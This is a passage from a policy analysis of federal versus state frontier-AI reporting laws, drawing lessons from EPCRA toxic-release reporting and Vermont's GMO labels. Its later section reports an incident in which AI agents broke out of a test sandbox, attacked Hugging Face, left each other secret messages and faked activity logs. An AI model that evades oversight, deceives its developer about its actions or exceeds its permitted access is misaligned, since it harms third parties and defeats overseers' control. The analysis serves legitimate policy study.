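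The EPA can seek daily penalties for a missing form, and members of the public can sue a facility that has not filed one. None of the state frontier laws lets the public sue over a missing report. The public's right to sue over toxic release forms has limits, however. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), an environmental group had warned a Chicago steel company that it would sue over years of missing forms, and the company filed them all before the suit began. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing, because a judgment over past violations would not remedy any harm to its members.

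Congress wrote the reporting thresholds and the first list of chemicals into the act, using lists that New Jersey and Maryland already had. The first forms were due in July 1988, less than two years after enactment. If the EPA had failed to publish a form, companies would have had to send the same information by letter. The FRONTIER Act has no such fallback for routine incident reports, which would wait until Commerce opened a reporting channel.

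### How states added to the federal duty

Nothing in the act shall "preempt any State or local law" (U.S. Code, 2008). EPA's *Can state and local laws supersede EPCRA?* describes the federal duties as "minimum standards" and explains that the agency cannot waive them for a company that already meets a similar state law, so a company may have to file twice.

Congress required uniformity for one document, the safety data sheet that describes a chemical's hazards. A state that began requiring these sheets after August 1, 1985 must use the federal content and format, but it can ask for supplementary information. An AI act could similarly create one federal incident form and let states attach their own questions. Developers would not have to describe the same event in several formats, though this would not settle how soon they should report it to each government.

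Massachusetts and New Jersey require plants to report much more than the federal form does. Suppose a plant uses 100,000 pounds of a solvent in a year, shipping 90,000 pounds in its products, treating 8,000 pounds as waste and releasing 2,000 pounds into the air. The federal form covers the treated waste and the air release. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 also requires the plant to report the total used and the amount shipped in products. Larger users must pay an annual fee and prepare plans for using less, which a state-certified planner has to approve. New Jersey collects similar data on chemicals entering and leaving a plant, and a 1991 law there added pollution prevention plans.

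In December 2006 the EPA weakened the federal duty by letting facilities use a short form, without release figures, for many more chemicals. California responded with a 2007 law that kept the fuller reports mandatory for facilities in the state, and Congress reversed the EPA's change in 2009. California could act because the federal act set a minimum that states could exceed. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, if Commerce raised a revenue or spending threshold and so freed a company from its federal duties, a state probably could not impose the same duties itself.

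### What the pollution data show

Reported releases of the chemicals originally listed fell by almost half in the inventory's first decade or so. On its own, that decline is poor evidence that disclosure reduced pollution, because the reporting requirement began everywhere at once and other pollution laws tightened in the same years.

Investors' reactions provide better evidence. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first published the data in 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Those companies may have had the most room to cut, so the result does not prove that publicity caused the reductions.

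Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared plants in states that added a requirement for pollution prevention planning with plants in other states, before and after the laws took effect. Reported releases fell by roughly 30 percent more where planning was mandatory, though the difference faded after about six years. Bennear could make this comparison only because states were free to adopt different rules.

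All of these studies of releases rely on companies' self-reported figures. The act lets a facility estimate its releases from information it already has and does not require it to measure them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors. Large reported declines did not always match declines in the monitor readings. The paper also found patterns in the reported numbers for lead and nitric acid that suggested plants were not estimating accurately.

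The reporting thresholds cause a different error. A plant that reduces its use of a chemical from 11,000 pounds to 9,000 may stop reporting altogether, so the federal database shows its releases falling to zero when they have hardly changed. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear used Massachusetts's more detailed state records to estimate that this could explain as much as 40 percent of the state's reported decline in the 1990s.

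Evidence on cost is thinner. A 1997 evaluation of the Massachusetts program found that the program's estimated financial benefits somewhat exceeded its costs, but much of the information came from the companies. This is not enough evidence to conclude that extra state duties usually pay for themselves.

### Vermont's four weeks of mandatory labels

Vermont's legislature passed Act 120 in May 2014. The law required labels on food made with genetic engineering, which changes an organism's DNA directly. The attorney general could seek penalties of $1,000 per day for each product, regardless of how many packages a company sold, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law*. Consumers would have been able to sue from July 2017.

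Food manufacturers challenged Vermont's GMO labeling law in federal court, arguing that it violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce and conflicted with federal law. The judge refused to block the law (Covington, *Court Allows Vermont's GMO Labeling Law to Go Into Effect*, 2015), and the manufacturers appealed. Developers might use the same three arguments against state frontier AI laws.

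Vermont began requiring labels on genetically engineered food on July 1, 2016. For the next six months, the state would presume that unlabeled food had reached stores before that date, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020). Food Engineering's *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law* reported that some national manufacturers had already changed their labels to comply. Others had paused shipments to the state, according to *Vermont Will Not Enforce Food Labeling Law* from IDFA, a dairy industry group.

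President Obama signed the federal act on July 29. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced on August 1 that states could no longer require such labels, and Vermont stopped enforcing its law the next day, according to High (2016). The manufacturers and the state ended the lawsuit a month later, so no court made a final ruling on whether Vermont's law was constitutional.

The federal act has two preemption clauses:

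- The first bars any state "requirement relating to the labeling of whether a food … is genetically engineered". It applied from the day Obama signed the act.
- The second concerns food covered by the new federal standard. As FindLaw reproduces it, a state may not "establish under any authority or continue in effect" a labeling requirement that is "not identical" to the federal one.

The second clause applies despite the first, so a state could arguably copy the federal standard and add its own remedies for violations. Another section preserves remedies under state law. But states had no federal standard to copy in 2016, because USDA had not yet written one.

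The first clause also ended a 2004 Vermont law on labeling genetically engineered seeds, according to VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016). The federal act did not replace that law, because its labels cover only food for people. The statement of purpose in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Senate Report 114-403* puts preempting state and local labeling rules for food and seed before creating the national standard.

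### More than five years without a mandatory label

Congress gave USDA two years to write the standard. The process went as follows:

- **June 2017:** USDA posted 30 questions for the public and received more than 112,000 responses, according to USDA's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018).
- **May 2018:** It published a proposed rule less than three months before the deadline.
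- **December 2018:** It published the final rule, almost five months late.
- **January 2020:** A two-year period of voluntary compliance began.
- **January 2022:** Labels became mandatory.

From August 2016 until January 2022, no US law in force generally required manufacturers to label bioengineered food. A missed deadline accounted for only about five months of that gap. Roughly three years of it came after USDA finished the rule, because the agency gave companies time to prepare, so a statutory deadline for the rule alone would not have closed the gap.

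One argument for the ceiling is that immediate preemption spared companies that had not yet changed their labels from redesigning packages for Vermont and then again for the federal standard. Congress could have kept most of that saving, and avoided much of the gap, by setting an early date for a simple federal text label and letting USDA work out the alternatives later.

Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, hoped that companies already labeling would continue voluntarily, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law*. VPIRG, an advocacy group, reported in *Sham GMO labeling law eliminates Vermont's Act 120* that some companies announced they would do so until the federal standard was ready. This somewhat supports the view that AI developers would keep publishing safety frameworks during a gap in the law. But the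 companies had only promised to continue, and those that had already paid to change their packaging had little reason to pay again to change it back.

### What the federal label left out

| | Vermont's Act 120 | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory from | July 2016 | January 2022 |
| Where it applies | Food sold at retail in Vermont | Nationwide |
| Form of disclosure | Words on the package | Words, a symbol, a scannable code or a text-message service, as the company chooses |
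| Highly refined ingredients, such as oil and sugar | Covered | Excluded if modified DNA is undetectable |
| Unintended traces | Exempt up to 0.9 percent of the product's weight | Exempt up to 5 percent of each ingredient |
| Enforcement | Fines; private suits from July 2017 | Audits, hearings and published findings; no recalls |

The federal standard covers the whole country, while Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but the federal duty was otherwise mostly weaker. The exclusion for refined food mattered most. About 90 percent of US corn, soybean and sugar beet acreage is genetically engineered, and most of those crops reach consumers in processed form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*. The Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) claims that refined foods account for about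 70 percent of genetically engineered ingredients, but the group represents the plaintiffs who challenged the exclusion.

USDA also let companies disclose with only a scannable code and the required instructions beside it, even after a study it had commissioned led it to conclude that shoppers would not have adequate access to the information that way. In that case, the statute required USDA to provide "additional and comparable options." USDA added text messages, but manufacturers did not have to offer them alongside the code.

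Retailers and advocacy groups sued in 2020. The district court found both digital options unlawful in 2022 but left them in force. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ordered the district court to end them from a future date. It also rejected USDA's reasoning on refined food, because a test that fails to detect modified DNA does not prove that a food contains none. But it upheld the requirement to say "bioengineered" instead of the more familiar "GMO".

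On August 3, 2026, the district court set January 1, 2028 as the end date for the refined-food exclusion and both digital options, eleven and a half years after Vermont's labels became mandatory. Refined food may still escape labeling because the appeals court accepted that USDA can set a minimum amount of modified material. Mondaq's *Federal Court Sets January 2028 Deadline For Changes To Key Elements* (2026) reports a strong possibility that the agency will use this power to keep its current test. The government argued in court that its mistake was minor because it could adopt the same rule again, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026).

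USDA's estimates supported the case for uniformity. The department estimated that the bioengineered food standard would cost $570 million to $3.9 billion in the first year and $52 million to $118 million in each later year. It put the annual benefits at $190 million to $565 million, mostly from avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the highest yearly cost after the first year. But those savings come from preempting the states, not from labeling food. Preemption without a federal label would look even better by this measure, because the estimate includes little or no value for what shoppers learn.

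### How far the comparison with AI goes

Vermont's experience supports the complaint that one state can set national practice. If a state with so few customers could make some food companies change their labels, California and New York can influence a handful of AI developers.

Different state rules, however, cost companies much less for AI disclosure than for food labeling. A food company has to print different packages, manage separate stocks and track which packages go to which state, while an AI developer can satisfy all three state frontier laws with one sufficiently detailed framework. Compliance would cost more if states began requiring different tests or different changes to the models, which none of those laws does.

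The evidence for a federal minimum standard in pollution reporting is also hard to apply to AI. Investors and neighbors can compare pounds of lead across thousands of factories because the reports are public and use a common unit. AI incident reports are confidential, and safety frameworks have no common unit, so publicity may put less pressure on developers. There are also too few AI companies to repeat Bennear's comparison with any confidence. Her finding about thresholds may be more useful. If a state asked for information that the federal report omitted, such as results from models just below the computing threshold, officials could check whether a drop in federal reports meant less risk or only fewer companies required to report.

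Some AI reports will contain details that could help an attacker, and chemical regulation also offers a precedent for restricting access to such details. Under the Clean Air Act, many chemical plants give the EPA estimates of how far a worst-case accident would spread. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to those estimates because it feared that terrorists would use them. The law overrode inconsistent state rules on releasing the federal data, but let states publish similar data they collected under their own laws. A federal AI act could protect Commerce's incident reports in the same way without ending any reporting duty that a state imposes.

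## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident under each design

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents took part. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it is a good test of what each law would require for an AI incident that falls short of a disaster.

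### Whether SB 53 required a report

California's SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore tested the attack against the fourth, which has three conditions:

- **Deception:** the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. They called this uncertain because public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had hidden their actions.
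- **Setting:** it did so outside a test designed to produce that behavior. They thought the attack arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- **Risk:** the behavior showed materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the attack was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

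The case for a report has since grown stronger. METR found in August that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That supports the first condition. On the second, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. The third condition remains doubtful. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute lists as ways a catastrophe can occur, but nothing they did came near the scale of a catastrophe.

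California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings on the faked logs about two weeks later, and it is unconfirmed whether the office has reconsidered.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due by August 4, fifteen days after it traced the attack. The report could have been very short. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it would have needed to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public would not have seen the report, because these reports are confidential.

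There is no public record that OpenAI filed one, but a confidential filing would not appear in public records. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymized totals, which may show whether it received any.

### New York's law and the FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition of an incident, so the attack would raise the same doubts. If the act had been in force and the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had to tell the state's Department of Financial Services by July 23. The deadline under Illinois's law would have been the same.

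The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would probably have required a report, because it counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that it never lost control of a model it could still shut down. OpenAI would have trouble making that argument. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

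OpenAI could also argue that the bill doesn't cover one of the models involved, because that model was unreleased and the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". This argument is weak because the U.S. House text requires each report to state whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if unreleased models were exempt.

If the deadline ran from July 20, OpenAI's report would again have been due on July 23. But Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and California alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack. If any of those signs gave OpenAI reason to believe it had already lost control of a model, a report would have been due before the agents reached Hugging Face. That earlier report would have been much more useful to officials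 than one about an attack the victim had already announced.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and any state attorneys general who had opted in would have received the report. The Under Secretary could require more detail by regulation, which California's emergency office cannot do. If OpenAI had failed to report, it could have faced the bill's daily penalties.

The public would not have seen this report either, because the bill would have made it available only to officials. Yet Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in the release from Jay Obernolte's office that the attack was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

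The public might have learned more from the licensed auditors (IVOs). After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer, a tier that would almost certainly include OpenAI, to obtain an extra assessment. The auditor would be entitled to access unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any material limits on its access. The developer would have to publish redacted versions of the auditor's regular reports within 30 days, but the bill does not clearly extend this duty to extra assessments.

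According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a second outside group, to an 18-day period ending on July 13. The two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated the attack and fixed the problem. Arnold and Llerena had listed several of these matters among the main questions the public needed answered.

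### What OpenAI disclosed without a legal duty

OpenAI announced its role sooner than the laws would have required, one day after tracing the attack and two days before a 72-hour deadline would have expired. It told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement, KQED reported. In September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. By the end of that month it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. It was also reviewing about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day (Infobae, *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos*, 2026).

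No frontier law required any of this, and the federal cyber reporting rule under CIRCIA was not yet in force. Opponents of mandatory reporting can fairly cite OpenAI's conduct as evidence that companies will disclose serious incidents voluntarily.

But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own role. Reuters reported that AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months later, and some only after independent researchers had found them. One was a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, it became public in September through Reuters' reporting.

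California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company had told the state about more than 80. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is right, OpenAI had not publicly reported more than 50 of these incidents. A legal duty to report would have made the most difference for those, since most had no victim who could announce them. The FRONTIER Act would have required a confidential report on each one that involved a frontier model, while SB 53 would probably have required few or none.

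Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. When a developer has disclosed nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no incidents or chose not to mention them.

### What officials did

California had barely used SB 53 before the attack. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By early December there was no public record of a lawsuit or penalty under the act.

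Attorney General Rob Bonta instead relied on older laws. In September he announced a formal investigation of the attack, and around October 1 he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he filed the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that its unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer.

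Bonta wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up related profits. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count differently, for example by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

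SB 53's duty to follow a published framework might also have supported a claim, since California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But Bonta would have to show that those policies were part of the framework, while the older law covers any misleading business statement.

The state obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents through its investigation, as no incident report to the state had included it. The investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena. California complains that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

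Officials in states without frontier laws also requested information from OpenAI. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a group from 15 states, including Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah, in making the request (Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential dangers to consumers. Reuters called the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack may not have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the breach in September. Neither inquiry had produced publicly known findings by early December.

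### The same attack under a ceiling, a floor and silence

The table assumes each federal design was already law in July 2026. It covers only reports about this attack, since attorneys general could use general law in most of these cases.

| Design | Report the law would require | What the public would learn by law | Who could sue over a missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws alone, as in July 2026 | Probably none; otherwise to California by August 4 | Nothing | California's attorney general |
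| Ceiling without federal duties, like the 2025 moratorium | None | Nothing | Nobody |
| Ceiling with federal duties and a working office (FRONTIER Act as introduced) | To Commerce by July 23, with access for attorneys general who opted in | Redacted reports from licensed auditors, some months later | US Attorney General and attorneys general who opted in |
| The same ceiling before the office opens its reporting channel | None | Nothing | Nobody |
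| Floor with the FRONTIER Act's duties | To Commerce by July 23, plus any stricter state report | The auditors' reports and anything a state makes companies publish | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Silent statute without incident reports (S. 2938) | Same as under state laws alone | Nothing | California's attorney general |

For this attack, a FRONTIER Act ceiling with a working office would have given governments more than SB 53 did. California would have gained the right to see a report it never received, if its attorney general had opted in. But it would have lost the power to correct its own law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Under section 9, a state amendment covering loss of control without injury would impose a "new" obligation on any reading, so California could not enforce it, except perhaps where it copied the federal duty.

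Bonta's lawsuit could probably still proceed, because section 9 preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. But OpenAI could challenge some of the orders he might win, because section 9 also bars any state "order" that imposes new duties on developers in its three subject areas. If a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to hire an outside auditor or report future incidents to the state, the company could argue that the order targeted an AI developer and so fell outside the exception for general laws. An order to isolate test systems better would be easier for California to defend, because section 9 does not cover how developers secure their tests.

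The result would have been different if the federal office had not been ready. If Congress had enacted the bill on July 1, 2026, the reporting channel would not have been due until December 28, more than five months after the attack. OpenAI would not have had to alert law enforcement within 24 hours, because the attack posed no imminent risk to life.

This gap would have made little difference to incident reporting in California, because state officials had concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Losing SB 53's framework duty would have mattered more, because until July 2027 no official could have penalized OpenAI under a frontier law for breaking its published testing commitments.

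Under a federal minimum standard, OpenAI would still have had to send Commerce a report by July 23, and California could have adopted the stronger reporting rule that the company requested. A state could also have required a public account of the incident, which neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act does. California's existing incident-reporting duty would have added little in this case, since its deadline is longer and its definition narrower than the federal ones.

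Under a silent statute like S. 2938, the Energy Department might have learned from its tests how well OpenAI's models could hack, but the company would not have had to report this attack. If a silent act instead required confidential federal reports, OpenAI's response to the attack would help a state defend a duty to publish. The company published a detailed account on August 26, 37 days after tracing the attack, which suggests that a developer can explain such an incident publicly within weeks.
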